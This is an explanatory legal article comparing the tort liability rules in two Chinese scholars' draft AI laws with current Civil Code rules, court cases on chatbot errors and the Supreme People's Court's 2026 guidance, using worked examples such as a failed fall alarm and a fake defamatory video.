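# Liability rules in Chinese scholars' draft AI laws

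## The two drafts and the tort law they build on

China has no national AI law. When an AI product injures someone, or a chatbot spreads a falsehood about a person, Chinese courts decide who is liable under the Civil Code, the general code of private law in force since 2021, and a number of narrower statutes. Since 2023, two groups of Chinese scholars have each drafted a complete national AI law with its own liability rules. A group led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy, wrote the Model Law. Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law and six colleagues from other institutions wrote the Scholars' Draft. Neither draft is a government bill, and no court can apply them.

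### Who wrote the drafts

The Model Law grew out of a CASS research project on how China reviews and regulates the ethics of AI. Version 1.0 came out in August 2023, and DigiChina published an English translation with the Chinese text that month as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The research group followed it with version 1.1 in September 2023, version 2.0 in 2024 and version 3.0 in 2025. "Model Law" without a number means version 1.0.

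The "expert suggestion draft" is familiar in China as a complete statute that law professors write to put their ideas before legislators. During the long preparation of the Civil Code, rival groups led by Liang Huixing and Wang Liming each published one.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proposed a longer text in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, seven months after the first Model Law. It appeared on 16 March 2024 on the WeChat account of a research institute at East China University of Political Science and Law. Six of the seven authors teach at universities in Beijing, Xi'an, Shanghai, Chongqing and Wuhan. The seventh, Cheng Ying, is a senior engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. The introduction to the English translation overstates the text's standing by calling it "a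 preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law". The Chinese title describes it as a draft suggested by scholars.

The two groups had somewhat different aims. Article 1 of the Model Law puts national sovereignty, development and security near the top of its purposes, while Article 1 of the Scholars' Draft begins with promoting technological innovation. Only one of the Model Law's 73 articles, Article 66, sets out when a company must compensate someone for harm, while the Scholars' Draft devotes seven of its 96 articles (Articles 85 to 91) to compensation.

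### Where the official law stands

China's cabinet, the State Council, announced in 2023 that it would work toward drafting an AI law, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023). The announcement came a few months after the release of ChatGPT and before either group published its draft. More than three years later, the law is still in preparation.

On 11 May 2026 the State Council and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the body that passes most Chinese statutes, both published their legislative plans for the year. Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) quotes the passages on AI. The State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive" legislation for the healthy development of AI. The Standing Committee made a weaker commitment, listing AI among the projects for the responsible bodies to research and draft, with deliberation to follow as circumstances allow. Zhi Zhenfeng,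 a legal researcher at CASS, told the newspaper that this makes AI a preparatory item. This means the Standing Committee has not committed to a first reading in 2026.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, has since spoken twice in more urgent terms. On 31 July its spokesperson, Jiang Yi, said it would speed up the law's progress, as reported in TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. On 3 November another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation and on separate rules for data, computing power, algorithms and important applications. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported this the next day and noted that China still had no dedicated national AI law. None of these announcements gave a date.

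Narrower rules may well come first. In August the Standing Committee took up a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that includes a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). When the next session closed on 6 November, lawmakers ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), but they passed no AI law. This fits the approach Zhi defended in the Legal Daily interview, which was to legislate field by field and write a single AI law once lawmakers sufficiently understand the technology, its industrial uses and how existing regulation works. Zhi listed dividing responsibility among developers, providers and users as a task for the next three to five years, so even "faster" legislation may not come soon.

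In October 2026, four institutes at Zhejiang University published another expert draft, also numbered 1.0. Scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) said it responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. It has no more official standing than the two earlier drafts.

This is the position as of early November 2026. The Standing Committee normally meets every two months, so it could take up an official draft at fairly short notice.

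### Three bases of liability in the Civil Code

Tort law is the part of private law that makes people compensate others for harm, whether or not the two sides have a contract. Articles 1165 and 1166 of China's Civil Code recognise three bases for a tort claim, which differ in what must be proved about the defendant's conduct.

**Fault liability** is the ordinary rule, set out in the first paragraph of Article 1165. Suppose a cyclist looking at a phone knocks down a pedestrian. The pedestrian has to prove that they were injured, that the cyclist caused the injury, and that the cyclist acted carelessly or on purpose. If the evidence on carelessness is evenly balanced, the pedestrian loses.

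Under **presumed fault**, in the second paragraph of Article 1165, the defendant has to disprove fault instead of the victim having to prove it. If a flowerpot falls from a balcony onto a passer-by, for example, Article 1253 makes the owner, manager or user of the premises liable unless that person can prove they were not at fault, perhaps by showing that the pot was secure and a stranger threw it down. The passer-by still has to prove the injury and where the pot came from.

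**No-fault liability**, under Article 1166, applies whether or not the defendant was at fault. For example, a dog owner must normally pay under Article 1245 if the dog bites a visitor, however careful the owner was. The owner can avoid or reduce the payment by proving that the visitor caused the bite intentionally or through gross negligence.

The difference matters a lot with AI because the company usually holds the evidence about whether it took care. An injured person rarely knows what data a model was trained on, which tests the developer ran before release, or what its engineers knew about a failure. If a court cannot tell whether the developer tested its system properly, the injured person gets nothing under fault liability. Under presumed fault, the developer pays because it has not proved that it took care. Under no-fault liability, the court need not ask about the testing.

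Courts cannot choose freely among the three bases. Presumed fault applies only where "the law" presumes it, and no-fault liability only where "the law" provides for it. Chinese lawyers generally take "the law" in these two articles to mean a statute passed by the national legislature, so a ministry's regulation would not be enough. Without such a statute, ordinary fault applies. An AI law could therefore change the outcome of cases even if it didn't change the rest of tort law.

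The legislature has used this power to draw quite fine distinctions. A dog owner faces no-fault liability, but under Article 1248 a zoo whose animal injures a visitor avoids liability if it proves that it fulfilled its duty of management. Special rules can also sit outside the Civil Code. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 presumes fault when an organisation's handling of personal data causes harm, and an AI law could do the same for AI. For now, fault remains the starting point. The Supreme People's Court confirmed this in its guidance on AI disputes of 7 September 2026, as the Tsinghua University law professor Shen Weixing explains in Zhejiang Online's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026).

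Product liability is a no-fault rule that already applies to some AI. Under Articles 1202 and 1203, a person harmed by a defective product can claim from its producer or seller without proving that the producer was careless. They must still show that the product was defective. The rule helps someone hurt by a faulty robot or car, but lawyers disagree about whether software on its own, or a chatbot's answer, counts as a product.

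### Developers, providers and users

Both drafts divide the people and companies involved with an AI system into three roles and attach duties and liability to each. The Model Law defines these roles more narrowly than the other draft does.

| Role | Model Law, Article 71 | Scholars' Draft, Article 94 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Engages only in research and development, such as designing algorithms, labelling data, or training and testing models | Develops AI products and services |
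| Provider | Supplies AI or related technical support, either commercially or to the public | Supplies AI products and services |
| User | Makes use of AI in accordance with its capabilities and purpose | Uses AI products and services |

In the Chinese text of the Model Law, a developer is someone who does only research and development. In the translation DigiChina published, the term refers "only to" those who conduct research and development, but in the Chinese, "only" (仅) modifies the activity. A company that trains a model and also sells access to it, as many of the best-known AI companies do, would therefore be a provider and not a developer.

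Read strictly, this would exempt a company that trains and sells a foundation model from Article 43, but not a pure research laboratory that trains one. Foundation models are large general models on which others build their own products, and Article 43 requires their developers, among other special duties, to set up a supervisory body composed mainly of outsiders. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this exemption. Who counts as a developer also affects compensation, because liability under Article 66 depends on whether the defendant fulfilled its duties under the law, and those duties differ by role.

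The Model Law's definition of a provider covers anyone who offers an AI service to the public, such as a free chatbot, whether or not the service is commercial. It also covers a business that supplies commercial AI to a single client. But a university that shares a model privately with another university, without charge or commercial aim, seems to fall outside the definition. A person who uses a tool for a purpose nobody designed it for fits the wording on users poorly.

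Zhang and colleagues avoided most of these problems because they defined each role by its activity alone. Under their draft, one company can be developer, provider and user at once. Suppose a firm trains a medical model and sells it to a hospital, which uses it to decide which patients to see first. The firm is both developer and provider, and the hospital is the user. Under these drafts the victim may also be a user, but a patient who suffers because the system ranked the case too low may hold none of the three roles.

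### The Negative List and critical AI

Both groups also wanted stricter treatment for some kinds of AI. The Model Law does this with a Negative List. Under Article 23, supplying a product or service on the list requires a government permit, while supplying any other requires only a filing with the authorities. Article 24 extends the permit requirement to research and development and forbids work beyond the permit's scope.

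A national AI regulator would write the list and update it periodically. It would have to weigh how important a kind of AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm could follow, including to national security, the economic order and individuals, if someone attacked, altered, destroyed or unlawfully obtained or used it. The draft contains no list, so it is unclear whether a medical chatbot, for example, would need a permit. Article 73 would require publication of the list only six months before the law took effect.

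To get a permit, an applicant would have to be a legal entity established in mainland China with a Chinese citizen in charge, and have specialist safety staff, an emergency plan and suitable funding. The regulator would normally have 45 days to decide once the application was complete. Permit holders would then have further duties. Developers would have to keep technical documentation and run a quality management system, and providers would also have to make sure that a human can step in or take over at any time. Failure to fulfil any of these duties could be a ground for a claim under Article 66.

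The Scholars' Draft has no such list. Its Article 50 creates a class of "critical AI" with four parts:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure, meaning networks and systems such as those behind energy supply or banking
- AI with a significant effect on personal rights and interests such as life, freedom and dignity
- foundation models that reach "a certain level" of computing power, parameters and scale of use
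- other cases laid down in laws and administrative regulations

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size. The drafters gave no figure for parameters or computing power, which leaves regulators to set the threshold.

AI does not need a permit merely because it is classed as critical. Providers must register within seven working days of receiving notice that their AI is critical. They and the developers must also appoint a person responsible for AI protection, assess risks at least once a year and prepare for emergencies. Under Article 85, who must prove fault in a compensation claim also depends on whether the AI is critical.

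Article 62 has the authorities identify critical AI and announce the results, and the registration deadline runs from an official notice. But Article 50 defines critical AI in general terms, without mentioning any such decision. Zhang and colleagues did not settle whether a court can treat a system as critical on its own reading of Article 50 or must wait for the regulator. If a system that nobody has officially classified contributes to a death, the answer could determine who has to prove fault when the family brings a claim.

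## Who must prove fault when AI causes harm

Suppose an elderly man pays a company for a fall alarm. A camera in his flat sends video to an AI service, which should recognise a fall and call for help. The same company trained the model and sells the service. The man falls, the service does not react, and the delay leaves him with RMB 300,000 in extra medical and care costs. He can prove his loss and show that a prompt call would have avoided it, but he knows very little about how the company built or tested the system.

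Under current law, a person harmed by AI generally has to prove that the company they are suing was at fault. Under the Model Law, they would have to prove that the company breached a duty, and the company could still avoid liability by proving that it was not at fault. The Scholars' Draft also requires a breach of duty, except when the service is critical AI, a class with extra duties. In that case, the company would have to prove that it was not at fault, without the injured person first having to prove a breach.

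### Breach of duty under the Model Law

The first paragraph of Article 66 applies when AI infringes an individual's rights and causes damage, and the developer or provider has failed to fulfil its duties under the law. The developer or provider must then pay compensation unless it proves that it was not at fault. The article does not cover users, so a claim against a hospital that only uses a diagnostic tool would be brought under the Civil Code.

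DigiChina's translation of the first element, "personal rights and interests", is a little misleading because a lawyer could take it to mean only interests such as life, health, reputation and privacy. The Chinese term, 个人权益, means the rights and interests of individuals, including their property, so someone who loses savings because of a faulty AI investment tool could claim. It is less clear whether a company could, because 个人 suggests a natural person, but the article's second paragraph, on calculating compensation, also includes the losses of affected "organizations".

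The Model Law does not specify who has to prove the breach. In Chinese civil procedure each side normally proves the facts it relies on, so the victim would probably have to prove it. The draft would at least create useful evidence, because Article 38 requires providers to keep records of their risk management for at least three years and Article 47 requires automatic logs. Under Article 36, the man with the fall alarm could, as a user, demand an explanation of how the service makes decisions, but the draft would give him no right to see the logs or the risk records.

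The drafters also did not say that the breach must have caused the harm. Under Article 44, a provider outside the Negative List has to file details of its service with the authorities within ten working days. If the alarm company filed a week late, it breached this duty, but the late filing did not cause it to miss the fall. A court would probably reject a claim based on that breach, either because tort law normally requires the defendant's wrongful conduct to cause the harm or because the company was not at fault for missing the fall.

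The strength of the "not at fault" defence depends on which duty the company breached. Article 38 requires providers to take "reasonable and necessary measures" against risks, and a company that failed to take them will struggle to show it was careful. Under the much stricter wording of Article 33, developers and providers should guarantee that their AI operates safely and stably throughout its life, in line with its intended goals. On a literal reading, a fall alarm breaches Article 33 simply by missing a fall. The victim would then have little to prove about the company's conduct, and the case would depend on whether the company could show due care.

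The Model Law's drafters probably based its liability article on Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which also presumes fault and has much the same structure, down to the method of calculating compensation. Under Article 69, someone whose data a company has leaked must show that the company's handling infringed their rights in the data and caused harm, and the company must then disprove fault. The Model Law also requires the victim to prove a separate breach of duty, which gives AI companies more protection than organisations that handle personal data have now.

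Later versions may have changed this. Zhou Hui outlines the liability chapter of version 2.0 in Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a set of short essays by drafters of both texts, and mentions relief for those who have performed their duties. Zhou, Cao and colleagues' *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, issued in June 2025, describes a new safe harbour for generative AI. Neither the outline nor the description covers who has to prove fault.

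### The two rules in the Scholars' Draft

Article 85 of the Scholars' Draft has one rule for AI in general and another for critical AI. Both cover harm to "others", which includes companies as well as individuals, and both make only providers liable. The alarm company is a provider because it sells the service. Article 85 would not cover a laboratory that only trained the model.

Under the general rule, a provider is liable if its AI causes damage and the provider has failed to fulfil its duties under the law. Zhang and colleagues included no exception for a provider that proves it was not at fault. They included one in the draft's next paragraph, on critical AI, which suggests that they left it out of the general rule deliberately and that a proven breach is enough.

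A court might still hesitate to read the article as imposing no-fault liability. In China, such liability needs a clear basis in statute, and the general rule does not mention fault. A judge could instead treat the breach as strong evidence of fault and let the provider rebut it. In many cases the two readings would lead to the same result, since some of the duties require only reasonable care. Article 7, for instance, requires providers to adopt "necessary" technical and management measures.

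For critical AI, the victim must prove the damage and that the AI caused it. Under the ordinary rule of presumed fault, the provider is then liable unless it proves that it was not at fault.

The two rules can undermine the drafters' clear aim of treating critical AI more strictly. Read literally, they make the provider of an ordinary service liable, but not the provider of a critical one, when the victim proves a breach and the provider proves that it took every reasonable precaution. One solution would be to let victims of critical AI rely on either rule, since the general rule covers all "AI products and services", including critical AI, but the draft does not specify whether they can.

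### What courts do now

A Hangzhou case shows how courts apply fault liability to AI. On 29 June 2025, a user asked a chatbot about applying to a university and got false information about one of its campuses. The chatbot kept repeating the error after the user objected, and generated a promise of RMB 100,000 in compensation if the information was wrong. According to the legal newspaper 浙江法治报 (2026), the user then pasted in admissions information from the university's website. The chatbot's next reply acknowledged the mistake and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for RMB 9,999.

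The court dismissed the claim. Two lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons set out its reasoning in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). The court held that the promise did not bind the company, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot act as the company's agent, and the user could not reasonably rely on what it generated. It also classed the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so no-fault product liability did not apply and the user had to prove fault under the first paragraph of Article 1165 of the Civil Code. The judges reasoned that generative AI has no stable quality standard that anyone could inspect, and that no-fault liability would overburden providers and hold back innovation.

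On fault, the court held that the law requires providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy but does not require every answer to be right. The company had put warnings on its welcome page, in the user agreement and in the interface. It had completed the required security filing and assessment, and it gave the court evidence of several layers of safeguards. The court also found that the user had suffered no actual harm.

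The case is a poor test of the burden of proof because the company showed that it had taken care, so it would probably have won under presumed fault as well. The judges' comments on other services matter more for the fall alarm. They would expect a provider to meet higher technical requirements where life safety or mental health is at stake, as in healthcare or psychological counselling.

CTILS dates the ruling to December 2025, while Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG dates it to January 2026. The January date cannot be right, because the court announced on 29 December 2025 that the judgment had taken effect. The court had not published the judgment itself by February 2026.

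Providers can lose under fault liability. People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) mentions another "hallucination" case, in which the court held the provider liable over a fabricated criminal accusation.

The Supreme People's Court's guidance of 7 September 2026, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), is known in English as the SPC Opinions. Article 3 keeps fault as the default and lists what courts should consider in judging it:

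- where and how people use the AI, and how autonomous and transparent it is
- its potential risks and how widely they could spread
- what developers and providers did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible
- how far the user could foresee and control the harm

These factors let a court expect more care from a company whose AI is dangerous, but they don't shift the burden of proof. The man with the fall alarm could argue that the company should have tested more thoroughly because lives depended on its service, but he would still have to prove that it had not.

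The SPC Opinions are neither a statute nor a formal judicial interpretation, as the lawyer Sarah Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, though they carry considerable authority in practice. Zhao reports that the court chose the fault rule because heavier liability could discourage innovation while the industry is young. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University defends the rule on the same ground in China Daily's *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use* (2026). Article 3 applies only where no statute provides otherwise, so enacting either draft would replace the default wherever the new law applied.

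Courts can also help a victim who lacks evidence without changing the basis of liability. The SPC Opinions do this for copyright, according to China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026). The copyright owner must first show that the AI generated the disputed content and that this content is substantially similar to the protected work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about its training data, the training process and how the model operates.

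The general rules of civil evidence can have a similar effect in other cases. In *智能汽车事故理赔举证责任如何分配* (Guangming Online, 2026), judges of the Beijing Financial Court illustrate this with a hypothetical insurance dispute. A policy pays up to RMB 4 million instead of RMB 2 million if the car's driving assistance was on when the accident happened, and only the carmaker has the data to show this. The claimant proves the accident, the loss and the contract, offers some initial evidence that the system was on, and asks the court to order the carmaker to hand over its data. If the carmaker refuses without good reason, or if the data has gaps or signs of tampering, the court can decide that point against it.

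The victim of the failed fall alarm could ask for the company's logs and test results in the same way. This would help if the company was hiding something, but not if it handed over everything it had and the records still did not show whether it had been careful.

### The fall alarm under each set of rules

Suppose the victim claims that the company never assessed how often its service misses falls. That failure would breach Article 38 of the Model Law, which requires providers to identify and evaluate risks before launch, and Article 9 of the Scholars' Draft, which requires them to assess safety risks. The table shows how much of his RMB 300,000 the victim would recover. "Probably" and "unclear" mark results that depend on interpretation.

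| What each side can prove | Model Law | Scholars' Draft, ordinary AI | Scholars' Draft, critical AI | Current law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim proves breach; company cannot show due care | RMB 300,000 | RMB 300,000 | RMB 300,000 | Probably RMB 300,000 |
| Victim proves breach; company shows due care | Nothing | Probably RMB 300,000 | Unclear | Nothing |
| Victim cannot prove breach; company cannot show due care | Nothing | Nothing | RMB 300,000 | Probably nothing |
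| Victim cannot prove breach; company shows due care | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The result under current law in the first row is only probable because neither draft's duties are in force, so a court would have to infer fault from the missing assessment. It probably would, since the Hangzhou judges hold services that affect life safety to a high standard.

A company could breach the duty and still show due care if, for example, it hired a reputable laboratory to do the assessment and had no reason to suspect that the laboratory had invented the results without doing one. The company would not be liable under the Model Law. It would probably be liable under the general rule of the Scholars' Draft, but if the service is critical AI, the company's liability depends on whether the victim may also rely on the general rule.

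The burden of proof matters most in the third row. The evidence does not show whether the company was careful, so the victim recovers the full sum only if the alarm is critical AI. The alarm plausibly qualifies, because lives depend on it. But if a court has to wait for the regulator to classify the service, and the regulator has not done so, the victim gets nothing. He could also lose under current law, unless the company withheld evidence and the court held that against it. The Model Law's result would also change if a court accepted the literal reading of Article 33, because the missed fall would then prove the breach.

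The table has no column for the Negative List because a listing adds to the company's duties but does not change who must prove what under Article 66. If the alarm were a defective physical device, the victim could also consider a product liability claim.

### Whether liability should follow risk

In the last row of the table, the victim bears the whole loss under every set of rules. Zheng Zhifeng of Southwest University of Political Science and Law, who belonged to the Scholars' Draft's drafting group, would change that for high-risk AI. Zheng's *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计*, published in a law journal later in 2024, calls for no-fault liability for high-risk AI, presumed fault for limited-risk AI and fault liability for low-risk AI.

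Zheng argues that no-fault liability for high-risk AI would compensate victims fully, spread the cost of the technology fairly, and avoid conflicts within the liability system. One such conflict is that a victim of a defective robot can already claim without proving fault, while the victim of an equally dangerous online service cannot. If fall alarms counted as high-risk, the company would owe RMB 300,000 even if it proved that it was not at fault. This is much stricter than the presumed fault in Article 85, although critical AI and "high-risk" AI need not be the same systems.

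Xu Rongling, in *人工智能侵权立法中的归责逻辑冲突与矫正* (2025), thinks that basing liability rules on risk levels confuses administrative law with tort law. Risk levels come from the European Union's system for regulating AI, where they help to decide which products need close supervision. Xu thinks tort law should instead start from the interest harmed, such as a person's health or property. Xu would leave protecting the public interest mainly to administrative law and add only a limited general clause to tort law for new kinds of risk. Xu also criticises the expert drafts for leaning towards the European model without working out how it fits with tort law.

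Xu's criticism does apply to Article 85, because critical AI includes foundation models above a certain size, whatever people use them for. If a model above that size leaves a key clause out of a contract summary, the provider has to disprove fault, but if a smaller model makes the same mistake and causes the same loss, the victim has to prove a breach of duty. A model's size might be a good reason for a regulator to watch its developer closely, but it is a weak reason to treat the two victims differently. The criticism has less force against the part of the definition that covers AI with a significant effect on life, freedom or dignity, because that part is already based on the interests at stake.

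Xu also accepts that AI can cause severe harm, that those responsible may well avoid being sued, and that information about its risks is costly to obtain. Others favour presumed fault for much the same reasons. A general clause would leave judges to deal with these difficulties case by case.

Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, would keep fault as the general rule. Wu argues that calling an activity "high-risk" cannot by itself justify no-fault liability, and that lawmakers should use presumptions of fault sparingly. An inquiry into fault lets a court look at what each party did. Wu would instead make up for the victim's lack of information by combining transparency duties for companies with rules on disclosing evidence in court.

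This is close to what the Beijing judges described, and it would address the most common complaint about fault liability, that the company holds all the evidence. It would help the man in the third row of the table less. Even the company's engineers may be unable to explain why a model missed a particular fall, and their test records may be too sparse to show whether they were careful. With full disclosure and ordinary fault liability, he would still bear the RMB 300,000 loss. Presumed fault would put that loss on the company, which could have kept better records.

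## Dividing liability among developers, providers, users and manufacturers

The fall alarm is a simple case because one company trained the model and sold the service. Often a laboratory trains a model, another company builds a product on it, and someone else uses the product carelessly or to do harm. The Scholars' Draft has rules for several of these combinations, but the Model Law says very little about them. In DigiChina's translation, Article 7 makes everyone "individually responsible" for their own activities, which suggests separate shares of liability, but Article 66 doesn't set out how to calculate them. A court would probably turn to the Civil Code's general rules on harm with several causes.

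### A careless user and a careless developer

Article 86 of the Scholars' Draft makes the user liable if the use of AI harms someone and the user was at fault. A developer or provider that failed to fulfil its duties under the law bears "corresponding" liability. Article 85 covers only providers, so Article 86 is one of the few ways to claim against a developer that does not itself supply the AI.

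Suppose a laboratory trains a model that ranks patients by urgency, and a software company sells it to a private clinic. The model ranks a patient too low, the clinic follows the ranking without checking it, and the delay costs the patient RMB 100,000. The clinic is probably at fault, because Article 72 allows AI decisions in medicine only as a reference. If the laboratory did nothing about the quality of its training data, it breached Article 45 and owes a share of the compensation.

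Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong (2025) argue in *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源* that users of generative AI should normally label its output and check the results. They say professionals whose use creates high risks should also control the quality of the data they enter and keep their systems up to date. These proposals give an idea of what a court might expect of users.

Zhang and colleagues did not explain how to calculate the "corresponding" share. The Civil Code uses the same word in Article 1209, on borrowed cars. The driver pays for an accident, and an owner who was also at fault, for instance by lending the car to someone without a licence, bears a corresponding share. Courts generally set that share according to the owner's fault. If a court set the laboratory's share at 40%, the laboratory would owe the patient RMB 40,000 and the clinic would owe the patient RMB 60,000.

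Yang Xianbin (2024), in *生成式人工智能服务提供者间接侵权责任的承担与限制*, proposes "corresponding supplementary" liability for providers of generative AI that breach their safety duties. In Chinese law, a party with supplementary liability pays only what the victim cannot recover from the main wrongdoer. Under this rule, the laboratory would pay nothing if the clinic could cover the full RMB 100,000, and at most RMB 40,000 otherwise. Yang would also let the provider reclaim what it paid, and would make it jointly and severally liable if it knew or should have known of the wrong. Article 86 does not use the word "supplementary", so separate shares are the more natural reading. Joint and several liability is the least likely reading, because the drafters used that term in Articles 87 and 90 but not here.

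Article 86 is also unclear about what happens if the user was careful. It covers the developer's share of liability in the same sentence as the user's fault, so a judge could read that share either as a separate rule or as one that applies only when the developer and user share blame. On the narrower reading, a patient whose clinic did everything right could not use Article 86 against the laboratory and would have to sue the software company under Article 85 or rely on the Civil Code.

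According to Lin (2025), in *L'I.A et la responsabilité civile*, a Chinese national report for a legal conference, courts can divide liability under current law by how much each cause contributed to the harm, with experts estimating the AI's contribution. But Lin finds no consensus in China on how to divide liability among developers, users and service providers.

### The safe harbour and a fake video

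Article 87 applies when a user commits a tort with an AI service, for example by making a defamatory video. It works as follows:

1. The victim notifies the provider and asks for measures such as blocking prompts or closing the user's account. The notice must include prima facie evidence, meaning enough to make the infringement plausible at first sight, and the victim's real identity.
2. The provider must promptly forward the notice to the user and warn them of the infringement risk. It must also take the necessary measures in good time.
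3. A provider that fails to take those measures in time is jointly and severally liable with the user for the additional harm.
4. A provider that knew or should have known of the infringement and did not act is jointly and severally liable even without a notice.

Suppose the owner of a noodle shop uses an AI video service to make a fake clip in which a competitor admits to serving spoiled meat. The service hosts the clip on a public page. The competitor loses RMB 20,000 in sales before sending the provider a valid notice and another RMB 30,000 afterwards. The provider could have prevented all of the later loss by acting in time.

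| What the provider does | User is liable for | Provider is jointly and severally liable for |
|---|---|---|
| Acts in time, so the later harm does not occur | RMB 20,000 | Nothing under Article 87 |
| Ignores the notice | RMB 50,000 | RMB 30,000 |
| Knows about the clip from the start and does nothing | RMB 50,000 | RMB 50,000 |

The competitor cannot collect more than its total loss of RMB 50,000. If the provider ignored the notice, the competitor could collect RMB 30,000 for the later harm from the provider, which probably has more money than the noodle shop, and the rest from the user. The draft doesn't say how the provider and the user then divide the cost between them, but Article 178 of the Civil Code lets whoever pays more than their share reclaim the excess from the other. If a court held the user two-thirds responsible for the later harm, the provider could reclaim RMB 20,000, as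 long as the user could pay.

A provider that acts in time may still owe compensation under Article 86. Article 47 requires providers to take measures against false and harmful content, and Article 48 requires visible labels where AI content could mislead the public. If the video service had not labelled the clip, the competitor could claim a corresponding share of the first RMB 20,000. The drafters did not specify whether the safe harbour blocks such a claim. Wu thinks providers should not automatically be able to rely on a safe harbour, even where the user directly caused the harm.

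Blocking a prompt or closing an account stops the user from making more videos, but it does not remove copies from a social network. If the later RMB 30,000 loss came entirely from those copies, the AI provider's delay did not cause it. The competitor would have to notify the social network under the Civil Code.

Zhang and colleagues evidently modelled Article 87 on the Civil Code's rules for online services. Article 1195 of the Code has the same requirements for a notice and the same liability for additional harm. The measures listed in Article 1195 are deleting content, blocking it and disconnecting links. Article 1197 has the same rule on knowledge. If a court treated the video service as an online service under these articles, the sums in the table would be the same.

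The Civil Code gives the accused user more protection than Article 87 does. Under Article 1196, the user can reply with prima facie evidence that there was no infringement. The provider must then lift its measures unless the complainant goes to the authorities or sues within a reasonable time. Article 1195 also makes people who send mistaken notices liable for the harm they cause. Article 87 has neither safeguard, so a business could try to get a rival's AI account closed with a weak complaint.

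Scholars disagree about how the existing notice rule applies to generative AI. Xu Wei (2024), in *论通知规则在生成式人工智能侵权中的适用*, argues that courts can apply it directly, even though AI services lack the usual procedure for replying to a notice. Victims could use chat records and screenshots to identify the infringing content. The provider would then have to prevent the AI from generating it again, but only for a limited time. What the provider must do would also depend on its business model and the state of the technology.

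Xiong Qi (2025), in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, would instead apply the copyright rules for sites that store users' files to generative AI platforms by analogy. If particular prompts reliably reproduce infringing content, Xiong thinks the necessary measures could include changing the model's parameters. That is much more demanding than blocking a prompt, but the list in Article 87 is open-ended, so it could cover such a change.

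Wang Chongmin and Gu Jiayuan (2026) argue in *生成式人工智能服务提供者避风港规则的类型化重构* that a uniform safe harbour cannot work because the risk of infringement varies with the output. Where the AI only slightly alters what the user entered, they consider the risk high and would add duties to warn of it and to block the content promptly.

Version 1.0 of the Model Law has no safe harbour of this kind. The CASS-led group introduced one for generative AI in version 3.0, launched on 29 March 2025, according to Legal Daily's *智能向善的新解法* (2025). Zhou and colleagues present it as a way to balance innovation with accountability, particularly where causation is uncertain or many parties contributed to the harm. Five days after the launch, MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) reported that an updated academic proposal, apparently version 3.0, would enhance the safe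 harbour for generative AI providers' infringement liability.

The reference to uncertain causation suggests that version 3.0 may protect providers in more situations than Article 87, which covers only users' torts. But neither description specifies what a provider must do to qualify or which losses it would avoid, so it is unclear who would pay for the harm caused by the fake video.

### Foundation models and the companies that build on them

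Article 90 of the Scholars' Draft deals with AI built on a foundation model. If the use of the model breaks the law and infringes other people's interests, the developer, provider or user of the derived AI is liable. The foundation model's provider is jointly and severally liable with them if it knew or should have known that they were using its model for illegal activities and failed to take the necessary measures, and damage followed. An exception covers open-source models.

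For example, suppose a firm builds a voice-cloning app on a foundation model and knowingly sells it to fraudsters, whose victims lose RMB 200,000. The firm is liable. If the foundation model's provider received detailed complaints from banks before the fraud began and kept supplying the firm, the victims could claim the whole RMB 200,000 from the provider. If the complaints arrived halfway through the fraud, a court would probably exclude the earlier losses, because the provider's failure to act did not cause them.

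It will often be hard to decide what a provider with thousands of business customers "should have known". Article 46 requires providers to restrict or cut off users whom they discover breaking the law, and to report them to the authorities, but it does not specify how actively providers must look for such users.

Article 90 also overlaps with Article 85, which presumes fault for critical AI, including large foundation models. A fraud victim might sue the model's provider under Article 85 without having to show what the provider knew. A court would probably give priority to the more specific Article 90 when someone further down the chain broke the law, but the text does not settle this.

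The second paragraph of Article 90 requires the foundation model's developer to sign a contract with the developer, provider or user of the derived AI. The contract must cover the scope of authorisation, restrictions on use, the handling of risks and legal liability. It could settle which company ultimately bears a loss, but under ordinary contract law it could not take away the claim of a fraud victim who never signed it.

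The developer must sign these contracts, while the provider bears the joint liability. This makes no difference if one company is both. But if a laboratory licenses its model to a cloud company that sells access, the laboratory would have to contract with customers it may never deal with.

Article 43 of the Model Law requires foundation model developers to take measures, such as stopping service, against other developers and providers that seriously violate the law. It does not mention users, so it would not oblige a developer to cut off a fraudster who uses the model directly. Foundation model developers must also write rules of use that define the obligations of the model's developers and providers. This is a looser requirement than the contracts in Article 90.

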